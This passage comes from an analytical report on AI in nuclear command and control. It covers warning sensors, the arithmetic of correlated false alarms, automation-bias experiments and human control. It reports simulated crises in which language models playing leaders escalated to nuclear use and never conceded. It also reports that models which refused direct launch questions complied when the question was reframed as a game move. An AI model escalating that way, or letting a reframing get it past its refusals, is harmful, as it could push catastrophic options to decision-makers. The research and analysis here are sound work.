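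0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.73)²] ≈ 0.83.

Planners guard against this by cross-targeting, or assigning different delivery platforms, such as a submarine missile and a bomber, to the same target. A program that assumed independence would be less likely to cross-target. Because nobody can test a war plan by carrying it out, such an error could stay in the plan for years.

### Options and advice in a crisis

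In a crisis, staff would have to adapt the plans quickly. Lin lists generating options for commanders among the AI uses whose benefits may or may not outweigh the risks. Conventional forces already use AI for similar work. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Scharre and Depp also mention the Pentagon's use of AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran.

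Speed of this kind could help a president by producing a small or non-nuclear option that the prepared plans lack. It could also narrow the choice. A president who sees three options will probably pick one of them, so the person or software that removed a fourth has influenced the decision without making it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. The president would then know where to ask questions. Disclosure would be more useful if staff also recorded the options the software had discarded.

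The Soviet Union set a precedent for using machines to advise leaders on an enemy's intentions. In the early 1980s, it used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness. Its output therefore reflected the leaders' own suspicions but looked like independent evidence. This bias contributed to a war scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer. VRYAN was primitive by today's standards, but a better program would not have corrected the choice of data.

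Lin also objects on moral grounds. He thinks decisions about nuclear use need wisdom, compassion and mercy, and that people without a real fear of nuclear war are probably the wrong people to make them. This is a reason to keep some advisers whose views do not come from a machine, though it does not show that human advice is always better, because fear can also lead to panic.

### Automatic retaliation

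Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a launch, but Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin came close to one in 2019. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave too little time to respond, and that the United States might therefore need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They wanted to deter an enemy who hoped to destroy the American command system before a president could act.

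Automation lowers the chance that an enemy will try such an attack, because the enemy can no longer expect to escape retaliation, but it adds a chance that the system will launch when there has been no attack. Both probabilities are small, and nobody can measure how much automation would change either. The proposal reduces the risk of nuclear war only if the first change is larger than the second. The United States already has missile submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, so automation would probably reduce the chance of an attack only slightly. A country with few weapons likely to survive an attack and a leadership in one city would have more to gain, so the idea is more tempting for smaller nuclear powers than for the United States, where Lowther and McGiffin proposed it.

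Some former Soviet officials have defended Perimeter on the grounds that partly automating retaliation reduces the pressure to launch early. A leader who was unsure about a warning could turn the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. This argument is reasonable for a system that acts only after a nuclear explosion, but it fails for one that responds to radar tracks, because such a system could launch while the leader was still waiting.

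### When a human in the loop is a formality

Most governments that discuss the subject promise to keep a person involved in the decision. Lin imagines a chain without people, in which the leader knows only what the machine reports. This would technically keep the promise, but the leader would be unable to judge the machine's recommendation, and automation bias would make the leader more likely to accept it. Lin also finds it unclear whether "the loop" covers only the launch decision or also the assessment of warnings and the recommendation of targets.

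He prefers the phrases "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment", which at least direct attention to what the person is supposed to do. Neither has a settled definition. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful control. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge of it, and an outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood the system and accepts responsibility for it. Lin's imaginary case fails the second condition because the leader is responsible but does not understand how the recommendation arose.

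Officials could turn these ideas into questions about a particular command system:

- Does the leader receive any important evidence that has not passed through the AI?
- Is there time to question the recommendation, and someone present who can answer?
- Could the staff produce an assessment of their own if the AI were switched off?
- When the recommendation is wrong, do people reject it?

Exercises could measure the last of these. Organisers would mix flawed recommendations with sound ones and count how often participants approve each kind. Suppose one commander approves 95 per cent of the sound recommendations and 90 per cent of the flawed ones, while another approves 85 per cent and 20 per cent. If a tenth of 1,000 recommendations are flawed, the results are:

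| | Sound ones approved | Flawed ones approved | Flawed share of all approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| First commander | 855 | 90 | 9.5% |
| Second commander | 765 | 20 | 2.5% |

The first commander is in the loop but barely changes the outcome. The second provides real control but also rejects 135 sound recommendations, which in a nuclear force would count against the "always" requirement. Participants in exercises know that no real missiles are coming, and presidents seldom take part. A good score therefore would not prove that control is meaningful, though a score like the first commander's would show that it is not.

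### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a simple version of this test outside the nuclear field. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

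Reliance on the AI was highest among people who knew a little about it. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 19 per cent for people with the least familiarity with AI, 29 per cent for those in the middle, and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. The pattern is still a concern for NC2, because most national leaders have probably heard a good deal about AI without having studied it, which would put them near the group most likely to switch.

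In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. Those rates include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

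Both groups also appear to have rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make distrust of AI a larger problem than excessive trust, but this figure may overstate distrust. Each of the 702 civilians played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice. The researchers say they selected only those where the AI contradicted the participant, yet they count 1,592. This suggests that the total also includes rounds where the participant was already right and had no reason to switch.

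Distrust of automated systems can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

The comparison supports the hope that officers can learn to use AI sensibly, but it does not establish that training made the difference. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but this knowledge did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for other factors. The cadets were also volunteers in their early twenties, and in the rounds that mattered they could check the AI against a picture. A president assessing a reported attack has no such picture, which makes another result worrying. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser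 as extensively tested. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible for aircraft recognition, but no one can test a nuclear decision aid in a nuclear war, so the same description could lead people to trust it more than they should.

### Would automation make a threat more believable?

A leader might automate a nuclear launch to frighten an opponent. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether an automated launch system would work the same way.

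Their participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin first gave only a vague warning against NATO missile or air attacks, then explicitly threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft. In one form of the explicit threat he kept control of the launch, and in the other he had handed it to an AI system that would respond automatically. They ran the study on two samples of the British public and on 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). The MPs read both forms of the explicit threat, while each member of the public read only one.

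| Effect of automation, compared with the same threat under Putin's control | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seems more likely to use nuclear weapons if NATO defies the threat | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No significant difference |
| Less willingness to defy the threat | Yes | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
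| Accidental nuclear use seems more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

The second public study used milder wording. It dropped a sentence telling participants that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) summarises the research as showing that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. That summary is too strong for the MPs, the group in the study closest to real decision-makers. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 38.5 per cent when Putin kept control and 39.1 per cent when he did not, though they were somewhat less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest in their 2025 paper that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have expected voters to forgive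 a retreat from such an unusual danger.

The experiment also removes doubts that would matter greatly in a real crisis by telling participants that British and American intelligence has confirmed the system is on. A real target would have to wonder whether Russia had built the system, whether it worked, and whether Putin could still switch it off, because software is hard to observe from outside. The results are therefore better evidence that a leader could be tempted to announce such a system than that the announcement would succeed.

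### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Newer models have since replaced all three. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more violent one, and only that side was told.

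At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents three cases. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the accident rule turned GPT-5.2's lesser choices into the other two. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

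Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game, but with one it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games. In a safety test with unlimited turns, the model would have appeared restrained, perhaps excessively so. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of deadlines.

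The wording of a request can matter as much as the deadline. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which tested nine models in several languages, reports that several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal in ordinary conversation is therefore weak evidence about what it would recommend inside planning software.

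These games reveal little about what a real leader would do. Payne's prompts gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. The games rewarded victory and had no real casualties. In the nine-model test, launching was always the best move under the rules and only one side had nuclear weapons, so a recommendation to launch may show only that the model understood the game. People also use nuclear weapons in war games. Schwartz and Horowitz cite games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which officers, officials and academics could launch cyberattacks on the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. This is far below 95 per cent, but the games differed too much for a direct comparison. A fair test would put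 people and models through the same crisis. Payne notes that Lamparth and colleagues did this in 2024, using a conflict between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive than the human experts.

Payne sees language models as a tool for studying crises, provided researchers establish where the models' reasoning matches people's and where it differs. He does not propose letting the models make nuclear decisions. The more immediate concern is that if staff asked a model for options and its answers never included a concession, the options given to the President might not include one either. Officials could check for this before adopting a model by running it through many simulated crises and counting how often its answers include a way to back down.

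### The case for more time and better options

Supporters of AI in decision support start from a weakness of the present system, which may give one tired person a few minutes to make a decision affecting millions of lives. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the supporters' argument, accurate early warning could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks and give leaders more time to consider a response. Shanahan is wary of AI in nuclear operations but accepts that better warning and awareness could be stabilising in some contexts.

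The argument that AI could give the President more time to decide is partly arithmetic. Suppose a missile will land in 30 minutes, and that detecting and assessing it takes 7 minutes, briefing the President takes 4, and sending and carrying out an order takes 8. The President then has 30 − 7 − 4 − 8 = 11 minutes to decide. If AI halves the time for detection, assessment and briefing, that rises to 16.5 minutes.

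Those extra minutes help only if people use them to look for evidence that the warning is wrong. Officials could instead treat the faster assessment as a reason to decide sooner. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", which could mean either. At almost no expense, a written rule reserving the time saved by AI for the President's deliberation would settle how that time should be used.

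The argument for better options is stronger, because it also applies to crises that last for days. A well-tested program could show that a smaller strike would achieve the same aim, flag an option that depends on a single doubtful report, or generate arguments against a view that all the advisers share. Human advisers do these things unreliably, especially when the President has already indicated a preference. Software would be safest here if it were used only to critique plans that people have written, because its mistakes would then waste a few minutes rather than produce a bad plan that might be carried out.

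Changes to the nuclear force could give a president far more time to decide than AI can. Lin points out that a country without vulnerable silo missiles would have no need to launch on warning. A president who planned to wait until the attack was certain, and to retaliate from submarines, would have hours or days. That president would have to accept the loss of the silos and rely on communications that still work after a nuclear attack.

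## NC3 as warning sensors, communications and command posts

A president who plans to wait for proof of an attack needs sensors that can confirm the attack and radio links that will survive it. Both are part of NC3, the means a leader uses to exercise NC2. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count over 250 components in the American system and sort them into early-warning systems, facilities, communication links and command posts. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, cite an estimate of more than 200. Neither figure is exact, because much of the system is secret. From the 1950s onwards, the armed services added radars, satellites, aircraft and telephone lines one at a time, without an overall design. The last major upgrade was in the 1980s.

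### From a satellite to a missile crew

If Russia launched an intercontinental missile at the United States, the warning and any reply would pass through six stages.

1. An infrared satellite detects the heat of the missile's exhaust. The present satellites, called the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), report a launch within minutes of lift-off, while the engines are still burning.
2. Ground radars pick up the missile once it has climbed above their horizon, track it through space and predict where it will land. The main ones are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain.
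3. An assessment centre compares the reports. For North America this is NORAD, in Colorado, whose commander judges whether the attack is real.
4. A command post connects the President with advisers and, if the President orders an attack, turns the order into a short encrypted emergency action message. The Pentagon's National Military Command Center normally does this. Strategic Command's centre in Omaha, a bunker in Pennsylvania and two types of aircraft can take over.
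5. Communication links carry the message by several routes at once, including satellites, ordinary military radio and very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater.
6. Missile, bomber and submarine crews receive the message and check its codes.

The link to submarines is the weakest. According to Saltini and colleagues, about ten fixed sites send one-way broadcasts to submerged boats. A crew can listen without revealing its position, but headquarters cannot tell whether an order arrived. If an enemy destroyed the fixed sites, E-6B aircraft would take over, using long trailing antennas.

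After two false alarms in 1979 and 1980, the Department of Defense issued guidance on "dual phenomenology", the comparison of two warning sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. But Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, thinks SBIRS data alone might be enough to wake the President. According to the guidance he quotes, two sources "help clarify the operational situation", which describes an aid to judgement rather than a strict rule.

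The geometry of radar coverage also supports Hays. A radar cannot detect a missile below its horizon, so for several minutes officers have only the satellite report, and they have to act on it if they want to use that time. For an attack from the south, there might be no radar report at all. Hays points out that the United States closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and that in 2021 China tested a weapon able to approach from that direction.

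### New satellites, radios and aircraft

The United States is replacing most of the equipment along this path. The dates in the table are plans, mainly from Cortino and Murphy.

| Function | In service now | Replacement | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning from space | SBIRS | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared | First launch in 2026; two polar satellites from 2028 |
| Communications that resist jamming | Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites | Evolved Strategic Satcom | 2030s |
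| Relay to submarines | E-6B aircraft | E-130J | Late 2020s |
| Flying command post for national leaders | E-4B aircraft | E-4C | Mid to late 2030s |

One argument for new warning satellites is that SBIRS relies on a few expensive ones, which General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called "big, fat, juicy targets". The Space Development Agency is therefore adding many smaller satellites in lower orbits. An enemy would struggle to destroy them all, but their data is of lower quality. Most of the sensors that detect nuclear explosions are on GPS satellites. These sensors would supply the most certain evidence of an attack, but Hays finds that upgrades to them have lagged.

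Engineers are also replacing analogue equipment with digital networks. The old equipment offers hackers fewer ways in, but it cannot run modern AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 officials and specialists, who thought much of the American system was too old to support AI in operations. They saw this as a chance to decide where AI belongs before the new equipment is finished.

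Certification may slow the adoption of AI in NC3 more than old hardware does. SBIRS and the present communications satellites have passed a formal process meant to show that they perform exactly as intended, even under attack. Many of the newer small satellites have not, and Hays asks how much weight officers should give to their data. Machine learning makes certification harder because engineers cannot test a neural network on every input it might receive. Retraining also produces, in effect, a new program, so certifiers would have to repeat their work after each update or forbid updates. Forbidding them would prevent the network from learning about new missiles.

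### What AI could do at each stage

| Stage | A useful task for AI | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellite | Telling a missile plume from sunlight, fires or a space launch | A false alarm from an unfamiliar reflection; a missed attack by an unfamiliar missile |
| Radar | Separating warheads from decoys and debris | Debris counted as warheads, or warheads dismissed as debris |
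| Assessment centre | Combining satellite, radar and intelligence reports | One error that looks like several sources in agreement |
| Command post | Summarising reports and tracking which forces are ready | A doubtful report that reads like an established fact |
| Communication links | Choosing routes, finding faults, detecting intruders | A lost or late order; a healthy link cut off by mistake |
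| Receiving crew | Checking that a message is complete and genuine | A real order rejected or a forged one accepted |

Of the NC3 functions, detection suits machine learning best. Countries launch hundreds of space rockets and test missiles every year, and analysts can usually find out afterwards what each one was, so there is plenty of labelled data on these launches but none on a mass attack. Sensors also detect things their designers did not anticipate. In October 1960, soon after the American warning radar in Greenland began operating, it picked up echoes from the rising Moon, and the computer treated them as a large missile attack.

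Finding faults is the safest use of AI in NC3, as it is for missiles and aircraft. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force has proposed predictive maintenance for communication systems too.

Using AI to route orders is more doubtful. Trevithick (2025), in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, reported that Major General Ty Neuman, then head of plans at the Air Force command responsible for bombers and silo missiles, proposed having AI find the fastest and most secure path for an order. Neuman's reason was that a human operator could not tell which of many paths an enemy had compromised.

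Present practice is to send the order by every available route. If there are four routes and each independently fails 20 per cent of the time, all four will fail together 0.16 per cent of the time (0.2⁴). A program that chose one route and was right 95 per cent of the time would lose 5 per cent of orders, about thirty times as many. AI would be more useful for repairing broken routes or finding extra ones while the message still went out on all the others. Hays considers it a medium risk that automatic rerouting could accidentally leave someone out.

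Neuman also wants a person in the loop, since AI is only as good as its data and corrupted data might otherwise go unnoticed. But he wants AI because operators have no time to judge the routes, and they are unlikely to have time to find corrupted data either.

Software that defends the network has a similar weakness. Hays describes research on programs that detect an intrusion and reroute traffic faster than people can. If such a program is too sensitive, it may mistake the unusual traffic of a crisis for an intrusion and disconnect a working command post, which could do the same damage as an attack.

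AI would help an enemy less with forging an order, because crews verify orders by their codes, however convincing a message sounds. That protection would weaken if software checked the codes instead and an intruder altered the software.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the bomber command's headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers called a threat assessment conference. Fighters took off, as did the President's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. Staff then contacted the satellite and radar sites directly and learned that none had detected a launch. Within about six minutes they decided the alarm was false. The screens were showing a training scenario that had got into the live warning computer. The officers never called a missile attack conference, the stage at which leaders would have considered a response.

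In a second failure, in June 1980, a faulty computer chip put the digit 2 where zeros belonged in messages about the number of incoming missiles. The totals changed with no logical pattern, and the sensors had again detected no missiles.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported one missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that the ground radars showed nothing. He also admitted he had been far from certain. Investigators concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust. Much of the story comes from Petrov's own account, given years later.

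Whether an AI model could have caught the 1979 error depends on where it got its data. A model connected directly to the satellites and radars would have found no launches and could have flagged the mismatch with the screens, but a very simple program that compared the two could have done the same. A model connected to the warning computer would have received the training scenario and probably classified it as a real attack. Nobody has recorded a real mass attack, so engineers would have to train such a model on simulated ones, and a realistic exercise would closely resemble its training data.

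Raw sensor data alone would not have been enough to identify the 1983 alarm as false, because the satellite did record bright flashes in the right places. A model that also had the positions of the Sun and the satellite might have recognised the reflection if its training data included similar ones, but the system was new, so there were few examples to include. Hays reports that the American military is now exploring AI to filter out solar reflections and space debris. Designers have learned from this kind of error, but the next one may have a cause that is missing from their data.

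Petrov's main argument, that a real attack would involve more missiles, did not come from the sensors. Engineers could build it into a model by having it classify any attack of fewer than, say, fifty missiles as a probable false alarm, but the model would then misclassify a real attack by a country with a small arsenal, or a single missile aimed at a capital. The rule would also have failed in 1979, when a false alarm showed the kind of large attack that planners expected. Petrov could judge that night how much weight to give the argument, though another officer might have reported the warning as genuine.

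### How much a second alarm proves

Real attacks are so rare that even an excellent sensor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in any ten-minute period:

- the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10 million;
- a sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks;
- the sensor gives a false alarm once in 100,000 periods.

There are 52,560 such periods in a year, so this sensor gives about one false alarm every two years. Now consider 10 million periods. On average they contain one real attack, which the sensor almost certainly detects, and 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

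0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1 per cent.

A second sensor changes this completely if its errors are independent of the first one's. The chance that both give a false alarm in the same period is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion, which comes to 0.001 double false alarms in 10 million periods. Both sensors detect a real attack 0.99 × 0.99 = 98 per cent of the time. When both give an alarm, the chance of a real attack is

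0.98 / (0.98 + 0.001) ≈ 99.9 per cent.

Suppose instead that both sensors send their data through the same software, and a fault in it makes half of all false alarms appear on both channels. There are then 50 double false alarms in 10 million periods. When both sensors raise an alarm, the chance of a real attack is 0.98 / (0.98 + 50), or about 2 per cent, so the second alarm adds almost no information.

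| Alarm from | False alarms of this kind in 10 million periods | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 1% |
| Two sensors, fully independent | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Two sensors, 1 in 1,000 false alarms shared | 0.1 | 91% |
| Two sensors, 1 in 100 shared | 1 | 49% |
| Two sensors, half shared | 50 | 2% |
| Two sensors, half shared, but each ten times less prone to false alarms | 5 | 16% |

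The last row is the most relevant to AI. Better software might well cut each sensor's false alarms to a tenth, but if it also links the two channels, the officers get much weaker evidence than two older, separate systems would have given them. Even one shared error in a hundred reduces near-certainty to even odds.

Two warning channels can make the same error even if they run different software. Their models may have been trained on the same simulated attacks, or both channels may depend on the same clock. In 1979, several command posts saw the same false attack because one computer supplied all their screens, so their agreement did not confirm the warning.

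Hays looks forward to AI that would combine many kinds of American and allied sensors into a single system, and expects it to reduce false alarms. This is attractive for shooting down missiles, because a mistaken interception wastes an interceptor. For deciding whether a nuclear attack is under way, separate teams should write the satellite and radar software and train it on different data, and each channel should produce its own result before any program combines them. Engineers could then test both with the same disturbances and count the errors they share. This would cost more than one common system.

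The workshop participants whose views the Federation of American Scientists summarised listed early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI. They were thinking of older, rule-based programs, which are predictable. But the calculation applies to those programs too, and a false warning that seems to come from two sources is about the most dangerous output NC3 could produce.

Requiring two independent sensors to agree leaves more real attacks unconfirmed. One sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks, while two that must agree detect 98 per cent, so the unconfirmed share doubles from 1 to 2 per cent. A country with submarines that can retaliate later can tolerate this more easily than one whose weapons might not survive an attack.

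The answer also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. In a severe crisis, analysts might put the probability at 1 in 10,000 for each ten-minute period, or a little over 1 per cent a day. A single alarm from the same sensor would then imply a 91 per cent chance of attack. The starting figure is a political judgement that no sensor can supply, and leaders who wrongly believe that an attack is coming will find a false alarm convincing. Petrov's alarm came when relations were very bad, less than four weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner.

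### What is in use and what is planned

In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. A year later Kimball described a race to do so. They disagree partly over what counts as AI, because much of NC3 has run automatically for decades. In the 1970s, American satellites already detected missile plumes by automatically recognizing their infrared signatures. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes present missile-warning software as rule-based AI, which follows rules laid down in advance. The software identifies a launch and passes the result to human operators for checking. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still called the existing systems semi-automated.

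Saltini and colleagues list other automatic functions: software that reports which forces are ready, tools that present options to commanders, and programs that compose an emergency message once a person has made the decision. None of these requires machine learning.

The clearest example of newer AI near nuclear warning is Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Mishra and Reiner present it as an improvement to early warning, but it mainly helps NORAD notice aircraft and other airborne objects, so it is not evidence that machine learning helps judge a ballistic missile attack.

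American officers have said openly that they want more AI in NC3. In October 2024 General Cotton said that Strategic Command was developing AI-enabled tools to support decisions. A month later he gave more modest examples, such as processing intelligence and knowing the status of his forces. Neuman said in March 2025 that AI "has to be part of" the next generation of NC3. Later that month, Strategic Command referred in its annual statement to Congress to "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Mishra and Reiner contrast this with the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which did not mention AI directly.

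| Use in the United States | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Rule-based software that detects launches and combines warning data | In use |
| Machine learning that combines air-defence data at NORAD | In use |
| AI for analysing data at Strategic Command | In use; the command has not said exactly where |
| AI that filters out solar reflections and debris | Under study |
| AI that chooses routes for orders | Proposed by a senior officer |
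| AI at the points where people assess an attack or decide on a response | No explicit policy decision, as of January 2026 |

The last row is Hays's finding, and evidence from spending adds little to it. The first two Evolved Strategic Satcom satellites are under a $2.8 billion contract. Hays describes their design as ready for AI in future, but this does not commit anyone to installing it. Saltini and colleagues expect AI in a new Navy data link, but they infer this from Strategic Command's priorities because the manufacturer does not mention AI.

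Strategic Command's public remarks remained vague in 2026. Salem (2026) reports in *STRATCOM* that in August Admiral Richard Correll named NC3 modernisation and the integration of AI as parts of the same vast effort, but did not say that AI would be integrated into NC3.

Shanahan's statement was too strong for the United States even when he made it, because senior officers had already announced their intention to use AI. It was better supported for formal decision procedures, where there is still no public sign of a plan to use AI.

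There is much less evidence about Russia and China. China has a simpler NC3 system with little Cold War equipment to adapt, and Saltini and colleagues think this lets it adopt new technology quickly. The Pentagon has said for several years that China is moving towards launch on warning, which would give it a reason to want faster assessment. Neither point is evidence that China has put AI into its NC3 system.

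Since 2015 Russia has replaced its failed warning satellites. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged one of its early-warning radars near Armavir, in southern Russia. While a radar is out of action, Russia may have only satellites covering that direction, so both improvements and errors in the satellite software matter more. Neither Russia nor China publishes anything like Strategic Command's annual statement, and their silence doesn't show whether they use AI heavily or not at all.

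So only one participant in Kimball's race has public plans, but the race could still become real. Attendees at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that governments would assume the worst about each other, for instance that a rival had connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system. A government that believed this might rush its own AI into service, and its rivals could see that it was rushing but not how the software worked.

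## Systems that belong to more than one layer, or to none

The four layers are defined in different ways. Stockpile programmes are a kind of work, delivery systems are physical objects, NC2 is authority, and NC3 is whatever carries out that authority. One piece of equipment can therefore meet two or three definitions. Some uses of AI meet none because they belong to conventional forces or to another country, but they can still affect what a president believes or whether a submarine survives.

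### Locks inside the warhead

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps the arming circuits from working until someone enters the right code. It guards against people who have the weapon but no permission to use it, whereas stronglinks guard against accidents. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes two related devices: one disables critical parts of the warhead on command, and the other may do so when it detects tampering.

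NNSA makes the PAL, which puts it in the stockpile programmes. But the PAL enforces the President's authority, which is an NC2 function, and the crew receives the code through NC3. The definition of stockpile programmes is too narrow here because it covers how a component is made but not what it is for. The lock's location doesn't settle the question either, because it varies between weapons. On American bombers, a "Code Enable System" controls the arming of bombs and cruise missiles, while land-based missiles need a code before they can launch. By most outside accounts, the W88 has no PAL at all. The Department of Defense avoids the problem by dividing its Nuclear Command and Control System into two halves, with NC3 in one and weapon safety, security and incident response in the other.

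For AI, it is useful to treat the lock and the codes separately. Software that stored or distributed the codes would be far more dangerous than a program that helped design the lock, which engineers can spend months checking. At present, a program that wrongly recommends a launch cannot arm a weapon, because it does not have the code. If the same network produced the recommendation and held the codes, a single fault or intruder could cause a false recommendation and also release the codes.

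A warhead and the aircraft that carries it can also belong to different countries and have separate chains of command. Some American bombs in Europe, for example, are for use by allied aircraft. Under the 1996 rules, an American unit keeps custody of the bomb until it receives a release order through American commanders, while the allied unit receives its mission through NATO commanders.

### Weapons, mechanics and guards

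Cortino and Murphy reproduce a Pentagon diagram that divides NC3 into command and control, sensors, transport and "shooters", meaning the weapons. Their written list of subsystems contains no weapons, although it does include the radio terminals that receive orders aboard aircraft and submarines. The diagram follows from a literal reading of the definition of NC3, since a missile is one of the things through which a president's order takes effect. The definition needs an end point, and the most practical one is the moment when a crew has received and verified the order, which makes a bomber's radio part of NC3 and the bomber itself a delivery system.

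Some equipment has two roles. According to the *Nuclear Matters 2020 Handbook* (2020), the E-6B relay aircraft can also launch Minuteman III missiles if their underground control centres fail. During the Cold War, the United States had a missile that carried a radio transmitter to broadcast launch codes. The missile was part of NC3 by function, but a treaty that counted silos would have counted its silo like any other.

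The military also tests the two layers together. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines a Strategic Command instruction on measuring the reliability of nuclear weapons. One of the instruction's measures is the probability that a crew will receive a valid order and do everything needed to "commit a nuclear weapon when directed". The damage-expectancy formula has no separate term for this. If a hypothetical crew succeeds 95 per cent of the time, a weapon with a damage expectancy of 0.66 has a 0.66 × 0.95 = 0.63 chance of causing the intended damage once a president has given the order. Software that checked incoming messages could raise or lower that figure without any change to the missile.

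American doctrine, as Shanahan summarises it, puts maintenance under force management, one of the five functions of NC2, and the Department of Defense counts people who maintain weapons and delivery systems among NC3 personnel. Read literally, this classification would make changing a bomber's tyre an act of nuclear command. It makes more sense to treat deciding how many bombers must be ready as NC2 and repairing them as part of the delivery layer.

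Mechanics' records do feed into planning, however. Suppose a predictive-maintenance program wrongly marks 40 of 400 missiles as doubtful. Planning software reads the readiness record and assigns a second weapon to each of those missiles' targets. Those 40 extra weapons are then unavailable for anything else, so the AI error may lead a commander to drop an option that the force could have carried out, even though nobody used AI to choose among the options.

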